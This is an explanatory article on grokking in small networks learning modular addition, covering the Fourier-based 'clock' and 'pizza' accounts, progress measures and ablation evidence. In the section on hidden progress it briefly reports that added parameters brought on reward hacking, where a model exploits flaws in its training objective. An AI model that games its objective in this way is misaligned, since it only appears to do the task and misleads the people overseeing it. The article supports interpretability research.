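# Progress measures and mechanistic explanations of grokking: the clock and pizza accounts of modular addition in small networks

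## The task, the delay and the mathematics needed

In grokking, a neural network fits its training examples early, gets nearly all other examples wrong for a long time, and then improves until it gets almost all of them right. Researchers have studied this delay most closely in small networks that learn modular addition, which means adding two numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. These networks are small enough to analyse in detail using mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computation a network carries out from its weights and internal activity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of that field, lists work on modular arithmetic among the studies that extended its methods from image networks to transformers, the architecture of today's language models.

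Researchers who reverse-engineered these networks describe the learned method in two ways, as a "clock" that adds angles and as a "pizza" that averages points on a circle. They disagree about how different the two are. Knowing the method also let them measure a network's progress toward it before its test results improved.

Modular addition takes two whole numbers a and b, each between 0 and p − 1, and returns c = a + b mod p, the remainder after dividing a + b by p. The number p is the modulus, usually a prime such as 53, 97 or 113. With p = 7, the pairs (3, 5) and (2, 6) both add up to 8, which leaves remainder 1. A network that has learned the rule must give both pairs the same answer, although they have no number in common.

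The task is convenient because it is small. There are only p² possible questions, 49 for p = 7 and 12,769 for p = 113, so a researcher can run a network on every one and record everything that happens inside it. Test accuracy can then be measured exactly instead of estimated from a sample. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested their networks on every pair outside the training set. Researchers also know the right answers in advance, along with a good deal of mathematics about ways to reach them. By contrast, nobody can list all English sentences or write down the rule that continues them correctly.

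This convenience limits what the result shows. Nanda and Lieberum wrote up the same research earlier in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (2022). In a later review of that write-up, Nanda called grokking a problem "where mech interp was unusually easy". Success here shows that people can reverse-engineer a trained network, but not that they can do it for a large one.

### The first experiments

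Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named grokking and first studied it systematically in *Grokking*. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024), the team, most of whom worked at OpenAI, discovered the effect by accident after letting networks train for much longer than usual. They used small transformers with two layers and about 400,000 parameters. Each network received part of the table for an operation on two symbols and had to infer the missing entries.

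The best-known run by Power and colleagues used division modulo 97, not addition. The network trained on a random half of the equations and got nearly all of them right in under 1,000 steps. On the other half, accuracy barely improved until step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. To show how late generalisation can start, they deliberately made this run extreme by switching off weight decay (a steady pull of all weights toward zero, which affects the length of the delay) and allowing ten times as many training steps.

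Division modulo a prime is closely related to addition. Every nonzero number modulo 97 is a power of one fixed number, so dividing two of them amounts to subtracting their exponents modulo 96. The network receives each number as a symbol, with no digits or order, so for nonzero numbers, division modulo 97 and subtraction modulo 96 differ only in the names of the symbols. The team also tried other operations, including addition modulo 97.

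The delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. On one table, for combining rearrangements of five objects, training sets of about 25 to 30% of the table were near the smallest from which the network could generalise. In that range, removing one percentage point of data raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50% but barely changed the time to fit the training set. With larger training sets, training and test accuracy tended to rise together. On some tables the networks failed to generalise. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they only memorised the training set, even when it contained 95% of the entries.

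Power and colleagues also plotted the output weights of an addition network in two dimensions and found the numbers arranged in a ring, where adding 8 to a number gave the next one along. The ring was a good clue to how the network adds, but a plot of the weights cannot establish that the network uses it.

Most later dissections use a smaller, one-layer network and p = 113. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the pairs and saw it generalise after around 10,000 epochs. An epoch is one pass through the training set, which here is also one training step because they processed the whole set at once. A replication, 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, used 3,830 of the 12,769 pairs for training. Accuracy on those pairs passed 99% at epoch 136, and accuracy on the rest passed 90% at epoch 10,017, after about 74 times as many epochs. With p = 53 and half of the pairs used for training,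 accuracy passed the same thresholds at epochs 93 and 1,637.

Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it on tasks with images, language and molecules. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression and other models that are not neural networks. A complete account of how one network adds modulo 113 may therefore explain that network's delay without explaining delays elsewhere.

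### The parts of a one-layer transformer

The network of Nanda and colleagues takes three symbols as input, a, b and "=", and outputs its answer at the position of the "=". Each number enters as a one-hot vector, a list of 113 entries that are all zero except for a single 1 marking which number it is. In this form 3 is no nearer to 4 than to 90, so any order among the numbers in the trained weights comes from training.

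The embedding is a matrix that turns each one-hot vector into a vector of 128 numbers. It is in effect a lookup table with one entry per symbol, and its entries are 113 points in a 128-dimensional space. The network adds a second vector to each symbol's vector to mark its position in the sequence.

Attention then carries information from the positions of a and b to the position of "=". This network has four parallel attention heads. Each head gives every position a positive weight, with the weights summing to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the vectors at those positions after a linear transformation. In an ordinary transformer these weights depend on the inputs (learned attention). An experimenter can also fix them to be equal (uniform attention), and then the heads can only add a's contribution to b's. With learned attention, the heads can multiply one input-dependent quantity by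 another, and this difference affects whether the network learns the clock or the pizza algorithm.

Next comes the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, a bank of 512 neurons. Each neuron forms a weighted sum of the 128 numbers that reach it and applies the ReLU function, which leaves positive values alone and replaces negative ones with zero. An output matrix maps the neurons' activity back to 128 numbers. Finally the unembedding, another matrix, turns these into 113 logits, one score for each possible answer, and the answer with the highest score is the prediction. If x is what the "=" position holds after attention, the last steps are

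logits = W_U (W_out ReLU(W_in x) + x),

where W_in and W_out lead into and out of the neurons and W_U is the unembedding. The lone x at the end is a skip connection, a path around the neurons.

Training requires a measure of how wrong the network is. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by the sum of the results gives probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the right answer's probability. The loss is 0 when the network is fully confident in the right answer, ln 113 (about 4.7) when it spreads probability evenly over 113 answers, and higher still when it is confidently wrong. Loss is a finer measure than accuracy because it can keep changing while accuracy stays at 0% or 100%. In the division run of Power and colleagues, the loss on unseen examples rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, then fell.

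Each training step moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and weight decay also shrinks it. With the settings of Nanda and colleagues, weight decay removes 0.1% of each weight per step, so a weight that nothing else acted on would halve in about 700 steps. Over a run of 40,000 steps, a weight stays large only if the updates that lower the loss keep restoring it.

### Waves on the numbers 0 to p − 1

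The tool that made these networks readable is the discrete Fourier transform. Take any table that attaches a value f(a) to each number from 0 to p − 1, for example one coordinate of the embedding. For odd p there is exactly one way to write it as a constant plus a sum of waves:

f(a) = m + Σ [α_k cos(w_k a) + β_k sin(w_k a)], with w_k = 2πk/p and k running from 1 to (p − 1)/2.

The frequency k is the whole number of cycles the wave completes as a runs once through all p numbers. The sum can stop at k = (p − 1)/2 because frequencies k and p − k give the same cosine, and sines that differ only in sign. For p = 113 that leaves 56 frequencies. One constant, 56 cosines and 56 sines make 113 coefficients for 113 table entries, so the rewriting loses no information. Each coefficient comes from multiplying every table entry by the wave's value there and adding up the products. For a cosine, this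 gives α_k = (2/p) Σ f(a) cos(w_k a), summed over all a. Every other wave cancels out of that sum.

A weighted sum of the cosine and sine of one frequency is a single wave, r cos(w_k a − φ), with phase φ. A quantity that depends on both inputs, such as a logit, can be written as a weighted sum of products of a wave in a and a wave in b.

Every table is a sum of waves, so finding waves inside a network is informative only if there are very few of them. The coefficients of a table of random values are spread over all 56 frequencies, so a table that needs only four or five has a structure that calls for an explanation.

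A single frequency also has a geometric meaning. The two values cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a) are the coordinates of a point on a circle, so one frequency places all p numbers round that circle. Here are the circles for p = 7 at frequencies 1 and 2, with 0 at the top and angles running clockwise:

```
            0                                   0

    6               1                  3               4


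            +                                   +
  5                   2               6                   1


        4       3                           2       5

          k = 1                               k = 2
```

On the left circle, the number a is a sevenths of a turn from the top, so adding numbers means adding their angles. Both 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 give eight sevenths of a turn. Because a full turn leads back to the start, this is the same position as one seventh, where 1 is, so adding angles gives the remainder automatically. On the right circle, each number is at twice its angle on the left circle, and the sums still work. Here 3 and 5 are at six and three sevenths, and 2 and 6 are at four and five sevenths. Both pairs total nine sevenths, a full turn plus two sevenths, which is the position of 1 on this circle.

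Because p is prime, every frequency puts each of the p numbers at a different point on its circle. (Modulo 6, frequency 2 would put 0 and 3 at the same point.) So any one circle is in principle enough for the task, and *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* notes that with p = 113 there is a separate solution for each of the 56 frequencies.

Each of 575-lab's trained networks had learned four circles at different frequencies. When 575-lab plotted the embeddings along the two directions of greatest variation, the circles lay on top of one another and formed a shapeless cloud that looked just like the embedding of an untrained network. Projecting the embedding onto one frequency at a time showed all four circles.

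### Hidden progress

When accuracy stays flat for a long time and then jumps, the network may have learned nothing useful during the plateau and eventually found the answer by chance, or it may have been improving all along in some way that accuracy doesn't measure. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) studied this question in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* using a different task, sparse parity. The input is a random string of n bits, and the label depends only on whether the number of 1s at k particular positions is odd or even. The network has to learn which positions matter. Google PAIR, a research group that publishes interactive explanations of machine learning, uses a version with thirty digits, of which only the first three matter.

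In the parity task, the label depends on three of 50 bits, and knowing only two of the three positions predicts it no better than a coin toss. There are 19,600 possible triples, and every wrong one also does no better than chance, so it is natural to guess that a network finds the right one by blind search.

Several of Barak and colleagues' findings are inconsistent with blind search. A random search would sometimes succeed early, but none of their million training runs did. The length of a run depended mostly on its random starting weights and little on which examples it drew. Their mathematical analysis offers a mechanism in which the average update to the weights is slightly different for the relevant positions from the start, and training amplifies this difference step by step. They proved that in an idealised network, the error stays at 49% or more for almost the whole time before success,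 even as the difference steadily grows. The main experiments drew fresh examples at every step, so memorisation did not contribute to these plateaus. When the team instead reused a small fixed sample, with weight decay, they observed grokking.

They called a quantity that reveals such growth a progress measure, and defined it as any function of the state of training that helps predict how much longer the network needs. Their example was the largest distance that any weight had moved from its starting value, which rose visibly while loss and accuracy stayed flat. They noted that the definition is very permissive. For example, if a program tries all candidates in a fixed order, a step counter qualifies.

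Nanda and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which a progress measure must change before the jump, vary more smoothly than the behaviour that jumps, and be causally linked to that behaviour. The last condition excludes the step counter. It is also the hardest to check, because it requires some idea of what inside the network produces the behaviour, which a known algorithm helps to provide.

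Researchers are interested in such measures because of larger neural networks, where some abilities appear abruptly as the networks grow or train longer. Some of these abilities are unwanted. Nanda and colleagues cite a case in which 30% more parameters were enough to bring on reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in its training objective instead of doing the intended task. If something measurable changes gradually before such a jump, developers could in principle see it coming. Loss is one candidate, since in language models it falls smoothly with size even where scores on particular tests jump, but it doesn't show which ability will appear or why. Developers would also need to know when to expect the jump. Nanda and colleagues could follow their measures through the plateau, but they had no general way to tell beforehand at what value the jump would come.

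## Taking one network apart: the clock account

Nanda and colleagues analyzed the one-layer transformer described above after it had finished grokking addition modulo 113. They trained it for 40,000 epochs with AdamW, a form of gradient descent that scales the step for each weight separately, using a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026), in *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, later ran the published copy of this network on all 12,769 input pairs. It answered every one correctly, with a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.9999998 for the right answer.

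Nanda's team concluded that the network adds numbers by adding angles on several circles at once. They called this method Fourier multiplication, but it is now better known as the clock. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave it that name because people add hours on a clock face in the same way. For example, three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock.

### From two numbers to a score for each answer

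For a single frequency k, the network first looks up the positions of a and b on the circle, which are given by cos(w_k a), sin(w_k a), cos(w_k b) and sin(w_k b). The embedding can store these values, so the network doesn't need to calculate them.

The point for a + b lies at the sum of the two angles. But the network has only the coordinates of the two points, not their angles, so it needs the angle-addition identities from school trigonometry. Write A for the angle w_k a and B for the angle w_k b, so that the sum's angle w_k(a + b) is A + B. The first coordinate of the sum's point is

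cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B,

and the second is

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B.

Because angles wrap round, this point is already in the position of the remainder.

The network then has to turn this one point into a score for each possible answer c. The score is the cosine of the angle between the sum's point and the point for c:

cos(w_k(a + b − c)) = cos(w_k(a + b)) cos(w_k c) + sin(w_k(a + b)) sin(w_k c)

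This formula also contains products, but c is not an input. The values cos(w_k c) and sin(w_k c) are constants, one pair for each answer, and the output weights can store them, so scoring is just a weighted sum. The angle-addition step is the hard part because the network must multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b, which no weighted sum can do.

The score reaches 1 only when c is the remainder of a + b, because every other answer lies at a different point on the circle.

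The example modulo 7 shows the arithmetic. At frequency 1, the number 3 has cosine −0.901 and sine 0.434, and the number 5 has cosine −0.223 and sine −0.975. The first identity gives

(−0.901)(−0.223) − (0.434)(−0.975) = 0.200 + 0.423 = 0.623,

and the second gives 0.782. For the pair (2, 6) the numbers going in are different, but the first identity gives −0.139 + 0.762 = 0.623, and the second again gives 0.782. Both pairs end at the same point, which is the position of 1 on the circle. The scores are then the same for both:

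| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.623 | 1 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −0.901 | −0.223 |

The answer 1 gets the highest score, and its neighbours 0 and 2 get the next highest. After the angle-addition step, the network has no information about which pair it started from. So if the output weights give the right answer for (3, 5), they also give it for (2, 6), even if (2, 6) was never in the training set. A network that memorises pairs one by one could get (3, 5) right and (2, 6) wrong.

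### Why the network uses several frequencies

One circle is enough in principle, as the example shows. With p = 113, however, a single frequency barely separates the right answer from the next-best one. Nanda and colleagues illustrate this with frequency 14. The right answer has a cosine of 1, but an answer 8 away from it has a cosine of 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is only one short of a full circuit. No other single frequency does better, because each has some distance at which the angle is just 1/113 of a turn from a whole number of turns, which again gives a cosine of 0.998.

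The right answer still has the highest score, but the loss depends on how far ahead it is. A lead of 0.0015 leaves the two answers almost equally probable. Scaling up the whole wave would enlarge the lead, but that takes large weights, which weight decay penalizes.

Adding a second frequency is much cheaper, because its near-misses fall at other distances. At distance 8, where frequency 14 gives 0.998, frequency 35 gives −0.990, so the rival's total drops to almost nothing while the right answer's total rises to 2. At distance 16 both frequencies are high (0.994 and 0.962), but frequency 52 gives about −0.65 there. (The paper prints −0.56, apparently a slip.) Here are the values for all five frequencies that this network uses:

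| Distance from the right answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 8 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 16 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

With equal weights on the five waves, the highest-scoring wrong answer is at distance 16 from the right one. It scores 2.59, so the right answer leads by about 2.4. For a lead of 10, a single wave would need an amplitude of about 6,500, while five equal waves would need about 4 each.

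### Waves in the weights and in the neurons

Circles and waves appear throughout the trained network, although the training data contains neither. Nanda and colleagues applied the discrete Fourier transform to the embedding and measured the strength of each of the 56 possible frequencies. Only six were noticeably present, and the later parts of the network make significant use of five of them, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which the team called the key frequencies. The weights of one attention head rise and fall at frequency 35 as a and b vary, and the activity of the first neuron does so at frequency 42. The logits could contain any of 12,769 products of a wave in a and a wave in b, but only 20 are of significant size, four for each key frequency.

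This shows which ingredients the network uses, but other methods could use the same ones. The account also predicts how the network combines them, and the team could check these predictions against the weights.

They began at the output end by multiplying the two matrices that follow the neurons. The product is a matrix with 113 rows and 512 columns, which holds the effect of each neuron on the logit of each answer. This ignores the skip connection around the neurons, but removing that connection left accuracy unchanged and the loss below 10⁻⁶. If the network scores answers in the way described above, every column of the matrix should be a mixture of ten patterns, cos(w_k c) and sin(w_k c) for the five key frequencies. These patterns reproduce the matrix with a remainder of less than 0.55% of its size, so its rank is about 10, out of a possible 113.

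Each of the ten patterns has 512 weights, one for each neuron. Applying these weights to the neurons' activity gives one number for every pair (a, b). The clock account predicts that for the pattern cos(w_k c) this number is proportional to cos(w_k(a + b)). For frequency 14, the two largest terms were the product of the two cosines, with a coefficient of 44.6, and the product of the two sines, with a coefficient of −43.6. These are very close to the angle-addition identity, which requires coefficients of equal size and opposite sign. The fraction of variance explained measures how well a formula matches a quantity, from 0% when it does no better than the average to 100% when it reproduces all the variation. A multiple of cos(w_14(a + b)) explains 93.2% of the variance here, and the figures for all ten patterns range from 93.2% to 98.2%.

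The account also fits the logits. There are 113³ of them, about 1.4 million, one for each combination of a, b and c. A weighted sum of the five cosines cos(w_k(a + b − c)) explains 95% of their variance. The sum has only five adjustable weights, too few for overfitting to explain the match.

Single neurons are less tidy. The team fitted each one with a single-frequency formula made up of waves in a, waves in b and their products. The formula explained more than 85% of the variance for 433 of the 512 neurons. (*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) works with neurons that are simple waves.) These 433 neurons fall into five groups, one for each key frequency, and each group affects the logits almost entirely through its own frequency. For example, the 44 neurons of frequency 14 contribute almost nothing but the patterns cos(w_14 c) and sin(w_14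 c). The network therefore runs five largely separate copies of the method and adds up their scores.

### Removing and replacing parts

A formula can fit a neuron's activity well even if that activity has no effect on the answer. Nanda and colleagues therefore carried out ablations, in which a researcher removes part of a network, or replaces it, and observes what happens to the output. These were the results:

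| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| No change | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the cos(w_k(a + b)) and sin(w_k(a + b)) terms in the neurons | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the logits with the weighted sum of five cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activity that feed the ten patterns | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
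| Remove those ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |

As the last row shows, the network does worse without the ten directions than a uniform guess, which has a loss of about 4.7, so nothing else in the network can produce the right answer. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits also raised the loss considerably, while removing any one of the other 51 did no harm.

In the other rows the loss stays tiny, and in most of them it falls. Keeping only the key frequencies in the logits, for instance, cuts it by 70%. That is what one would expect if the discarded parts are mostly noise. The percentages do make the improvement look more important than it is, because the network was already answering every question correctly with near certainty. (Ablations of this kind, repeated on copies saved during training, are the basis of the measures called restricted loss and excluded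 loss.)

### Where the multiplication happens

The multiplication can happen in the attention heads, where both the attention weights and the vectors they average depend on the inputs. Zhong and colleagues consider this crucial to the clock method.

In this network, the "=" position gives itself almost no weight, between 0.1% and 0.4%, so each head divides its attention between a and b. How it does so depends on a score for each number. The weight on a is an S-shaped function of the score of a minus the score of b. Nanda and colleagues found that in every head the scores follow a wave of a single frequency, and that a straight line is a good substitute for the S-shaped function over the range the network uses. Putting in the straight line even lowered the loss slightly, from 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.12 × 10⁻⁷. The weight on a is then approximately

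½ + s(a) − s(b),

where s is a wave of one frequency, and the weight on b is ½ − s(a) + s(b). This formula explains 98% to 99% of the variance in the weights of all four heads.

The products appear when these weights meet the vectors. Write v(a) and v(b) for the vectors that the head takes from the two positions. Its output is

½(v(a) + v(b)) + s(a)v(a) + s(b)v(b) − s(a)v(b) − s(b)v(a).

Each of the last two terms is the product of a function of a alone and a function of b alone. If s is a cosine and one coordinate of v is the sine of the same frequency, then in that coordinate the two terms add up to a multiple of sin(w_k(a + b)), by the second identity.

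Two of the four heads work like this, one at frequency 35 and the other at frequency 52. The weights of the other two heads both vary at frequency 42, but when one head shifts weight towards a, the other shifts nearly the same amount towards b. From each position, these two heads take almost identical vectors, which contain all five key frequencies. When the network adds their outputs, the varying parts cancel, leaving v(a) + v(b), so the pair only makes the embedding's waves larger. Nanda's team suspect that weight decay keeps the embedding small and that the two heads compensate for it, but they did not test this.

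So attention supplies products at only two of the five key frequencies. At 14, 41 and 42, the neurons receive the waves of a and b as sums, so by elimination the products must come from the ReLU function. Any function with a bend in it can produce products from sums. For example, squaring x + y gives 2xy along with x² and y². ReLU has a sharp corner instead of a smooth curve, but has a similar effect.

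The least understood part of the account was how the neurons do this. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out that the original analysis described the neurons' inputs and outputs, but not how the neurons turn one into the other. Verifying that step required running the neurons on every possible pair of numbers.

### Other seeds, depths and primes

A method found in one network could be an accident of its random starting weights, so Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks that differed only in the random seed. Each had three or four key frequencies, and the set was different every time (2, 9, 19 and 31 in one network, and 40, 44 and 53 in another). The neurons' activity matched the waves in a + b as well as before, with 93% to 99% of the variance explained. Removing the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and removing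 all the others lowered it.

It makes sense that the frequencies vary, because nothing in the task favours one over another. Each number enters the network as an arbitrary symbol, so multiplying every number by the same nonzero constant modulo 113 only relabels the symbols and leaves the task unchanged. Such a relabelling can turn any frequency into any other.

The team then varied the amount of training data, the number of layers and the prime, and in some runs replaced weight decay with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step. The last column below gives the share of the variance in the logits that a weighted sum of cos(w_k(a + b − c)) explains:

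| Networks | Runs | Key frequencies per run | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 113, trained on 40% to 90% of pairs | 6 | 2 to 5 | 63.9% to 99.0% |
| p = 113, two layers | 5 | 3 to 5 | 84.0% to 91.8% |
| p = 53 | 5 | 3 to 4 | 88.5% to 98.2% |
| p = 109 | 5 | 4 to 5 | 95.2% to 98.5% |
| p = 113, dropout rate 0.5 | 3 | 5 to 7 | 86.1% to 89.4% |
| p = 113, dropout rate 0.2 | 3 | 8 to 9 | 71.3% to 74.2% |

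They concluded that every network that was trained with weight decay and generalised correctly used some variation of the method. The figures support this well for most of these runs. The outlier, 63.9%, comes from a network that was trained on 80% of the pairs and had only two key frequencies. The other networks in that row were all above 91%.

Dropout weakened the fit, most of all at the lower rate. These networks used more frequencies, and their embeddings no longer consisted of just a few waves. The team suggested that the networks may have needed more training, since grokking seemed to take much longer with dropout. Another possible reason is that dropout encourages redundancy, because a network that loses random neurons at every step needs spare ones that do the same work.

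### What a good fit leaves open

The match with the logits is weaker evidence for the clock than it seems, because the rival pizza method, which averages the two points on the circle, produces nearly the same logits. Its formula is also built on cos(w_k(a + b − c)) and differs only by a factor that depends on a − b. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, generated artificial logits from each formula and fitted them with the other. The wrong formula explained 81% of the variance in both cases.

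Trained networks are just as ambiguous. Zhong and colleagues examined a network with uniform attention, which cannot multiply a by b in its attention heads. When they kept one circle of its embedding at a time, the clock formula still explained about 75% of the variance in the logits, while the pizza formula explained 99%. In a similar network that Yip and colleagues studied, the clock formula explained more than the pizza formula, 98% to 86%. Yet they traced the main computation in that network's neurons to the pizza method. Weaker waves at doubled frequencies made the logits look more like those of a clock.

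The 95% fit in the original network therefore cannot establish how it computes its logits. The attention heads are better evidence because the multiplication is visible in their weights, but only for frequencies 35 and 52. For the other three frequencies, the case for multiplication depends on the neurons' outputs.

The clock account also doesn't explain 5% of the variance in the logits, the 79 neurons that no single-frequency formula fits well, or a sixth frequency in the embedding that the later layers hardly use. The ablations suggest that much of this is unnecessary for the right answer, but they don't show what it is or where it came from.

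The unexplained part can be much larger. Sager and colleagues trained networks without attention on addition modulo 31, and the cosine formula explained only 57% of the variance in the logits. Yet the formula alone picked the right answer for every pair outside the training set. They also checked whether the remaining 43% might come from a second method. If so, the unexplained part would be expected to look similar in networks with different starting weights, but the correlation between networks was only 0.235.

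The word "multiplication" describes the original network's computation only loosely. Fuentes and colleagues tested how the network's neurons respond when its inputs move slightly away from the 113 points it was trained on. They isolated one key frequency at a time, shifted one input's position in the plane of the circle by a tiny amount, and measured the effect on the neurons' output at the same frequency. If the network multiplied the two points as complex numbers, a tiny circle of shifts in the input would produce a tiny circle in the output. Instead it typically produced an ellipse about 1.9 to 2.6 times as long as it was wide. The output was also a mirror image of what multiplication would give at 1% of the positions tested at frequency 14 and 21% at frequency 42.

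These distortions were almost unrelated to how clearly the network favoured the right answer on a given pair. Training used only whole numbers, so it didn't require the network to get the positions in between right.

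## Changing the architecture: the pizza account

To find out how far the clock depends on multiplication in the attention heads, Zhong and colleagues trained a network whose heads cannot multiply. Their Model A is a one-layer transformer with uniform attention, and their Model B has the same design with learned attention. Both learned to add modulo 59 without errors, but the team concluded that only Model B uses the clock, while Model A uses the pizza. (One sentence in their paper swaps the two labels.)

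Each model has embeddings of 128 numbers, four attention heads and 512 neurons. The input is a and b, without the "=". The team trained on 80% of the 3,481 pairs for 20,000 epochs, with a weight decay of 2. They chose a small modulus and a large training set to make training fast, so their results are about trained networks, not the delay before generalisation.

The heads of Model A can only add, so its neurons receive a sum in which a and b have the same role, except that a skip connection also carries b's own vector past the heads. Any processing beyond addition has to happen in the neurons.

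### From the midpoint to the answer

Like the clock, the pizza starts by placing the numbers on a circle. A and B again stand for the angles w_k a and w_k b. Adding the two points and halving the result gives the midpoint between them, which has the coordinates

(cos A + cos B)/2 = cos((A − B)/2) cos((A + B)/2)

(sin A + sin B)/2 = cos((A − B)/2) sin((A + B)/2).

The midpoint therefore lies at a distance of |cos((A − B)/2)| from the centre. Its direction is the average angle (A + B)/2, or the opposite if cos((A − B)/2) is negative.

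Zhong and colleagues illustrate this on a clock face. The midpoint of 2 and 3 lies in the direction the hour hand points at half past two. The midpoints of 1 and 4 and of 12 and 5 lie in the same direction, but closer to the centre. The other pairs that add up to 5 modulo 12 are 11 and 6, 10 and 7, and 9 and 8, and their midpoints lie on the opposite side of the centre, towards half past eight. So all the midpoints for one answer are on a single line through the centre. The regions closest to these lines divide the disc into slices, two opposite slices for each answer, which give the pizza its name.

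To read off the answer, the network has to undo the halving of the angle and treat opposite directions as the same. Doubling the angle does both, because half a turn doubled is a full turn. Absolute values can do the doubling approximately:

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t.

The two sides agree exactly at every multiple of an eighth of a turn and never differ by more than about 0.17. Now let x and y be the coordinates of the midpoint, and let m be its distance from the centre, |cos((A − B)/2)|. Then

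|x| − |y| ≈ m cos(A + B)

(|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2 ≈ m sin(A + B).

The formula for the sine is the same as the one for the cosine, with the axes turned by 45 degrees. Together they give the point that the clock gets by multiplying, except that it is closer to the centre by the factor m. The output weights can then score each answer c in the same way as in the clock, and the logit is

|cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| · cos(w_k(a + b − c)).

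Two ReLU neurons with opposite input weights can compute an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The two formulas above therefore need only eight neurons. The clock's products are harder to compute, because doubling both inputs quadruples their product but only doubles an absolute value or the output of a ReLU neuron without an offset. Networks can still approximate products with enough neurons, but Zhong and colleagues expected the pizza to be easier to learn.

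The factor m does not depend on the particular formulas. Zhong and colleagues proved that if a weighted sum of cos A, sin A, cos B and sin B is unchanged when a and b are swapped, it equals cos((A − B)/2) times some function of a + b. All the neurons' inputs at this frequency therefore shrink together when the midpoint is near the centre. This is why the team identifies a pizza by the factor m in its logits rather than by the exact wiring of its neurons.

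They did examine the wiring of one further network, which adds the two embeddings and passes the sum through two layers of neurons, without attention. Removing the ReLU from the second layer left accuracy at 100%. In the first layer, 44 neurons were used for one of the circles, each responding to the midpoint along a different direction. Their weighted sum followed a wave at twice the midpoint's angle much more closely than the eight-neuron version would. (Yip and colleagues later explained why such sums are accurate.) Most neurons were used for only one circle, so the network ran several copies of the pizza algorithm in parallel with little interference.

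### Points on opposite sides

The pairs (3, 5) and (2, 6) modulo 7, which both have the answer 1, show a weakness of the pizza algorithm. At frequency 1, the midpoint of 3 and 5 is at (−0.562, −0.271), and the midpoint of 2 and 6 is at (0.200, 0.097). These midpoints lie on a line through the centre, on opposite sides, at distances of 0.623 and 0.223. The formulas with absolute values give the point (0.291, 0.383) for (3, 5), at an angle of 52.7 degrees. For (2, 6) they give (0.104, 0.137), at the same angle but closer to the centre. The number 1 is at 51.4 degrees and its neighbours are 51.4 degrees away on either side, so the approximation is good enough to pick the right answer.

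The clock gave the right answer a score of 1 for both pairs. In the pizza, the score is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, and this depends on which pair it came from:

| Frequency | Right answer's score for (3, 5) | Right answer's score for (2, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.623 | 0.223 |
| 2 | 0.223 | 0.901 |
| 3 | 0.901 | 0.623 |
| Total | 1.747 | 1.747 |

The numbers 2 and 6 are nearly opposite each other on the circle of frequency 1, so their midpoint is close to the centre and the right answer leads the next-best one by only 0.084. On the circle of frequency 2, the same numbers are neighbours, and the right answer's score is 0.901. Adding the scores from both frequencies increases the right answer's lead to 0.76. With all three frequencies, the right answer's total is the same for every pair of different numbers.

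If two points are exactly opposite, their midpoint is the centre of the circle. On a clock face, this happens with 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9. These pairs have different sums but the same midpoint, so the midpoint alone can't identify the sum. When p is odd, no two points are exactly opposite, so in principle one circle still gives the right answer every time. In practice, the right answer's lead is so small that even a tiny error can change the prediction. On one circle with p = 59, the lead is 0.0057 when a and b are equal and about 0.00015 when they are as nearly opposite as possible.

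### Isolating the circles

Zhong and colleagues tested this account by reducing a trained network's embedding and running the rest of the network unchanged. They calculated the embedding's principal components, which are the directions in which its vectors vary most, and kept only two at a time. In both models, each of the leading pairs of components formed a circle.

With one circle, Model A was right on 32.8% of pairs, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b. With three circles it reached 91.4%. (Elsewhere the paper gives 99.7% for its three main circles, without explaining the difference.) Model B reached 100% with three circles, and its accuracy with one circle did not depend on a − b. The two formulas predict both results. But the gain from extra circles is not specific to the pizza. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, ran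 a similar experiment on networks that receive the two embeddings side by side instead of added together. One circle was not enough for those networks either, two left a high loss, and three brought it close to zero.

The fits to the logits mentioned earlier, 99% for the pizza formula and 75% for the clock formula, come from isolating Model A's three main circles one at a time. Isolating them matters here because the logits of a whole network add up several pizzas, which partly hides the dependence on a − b.

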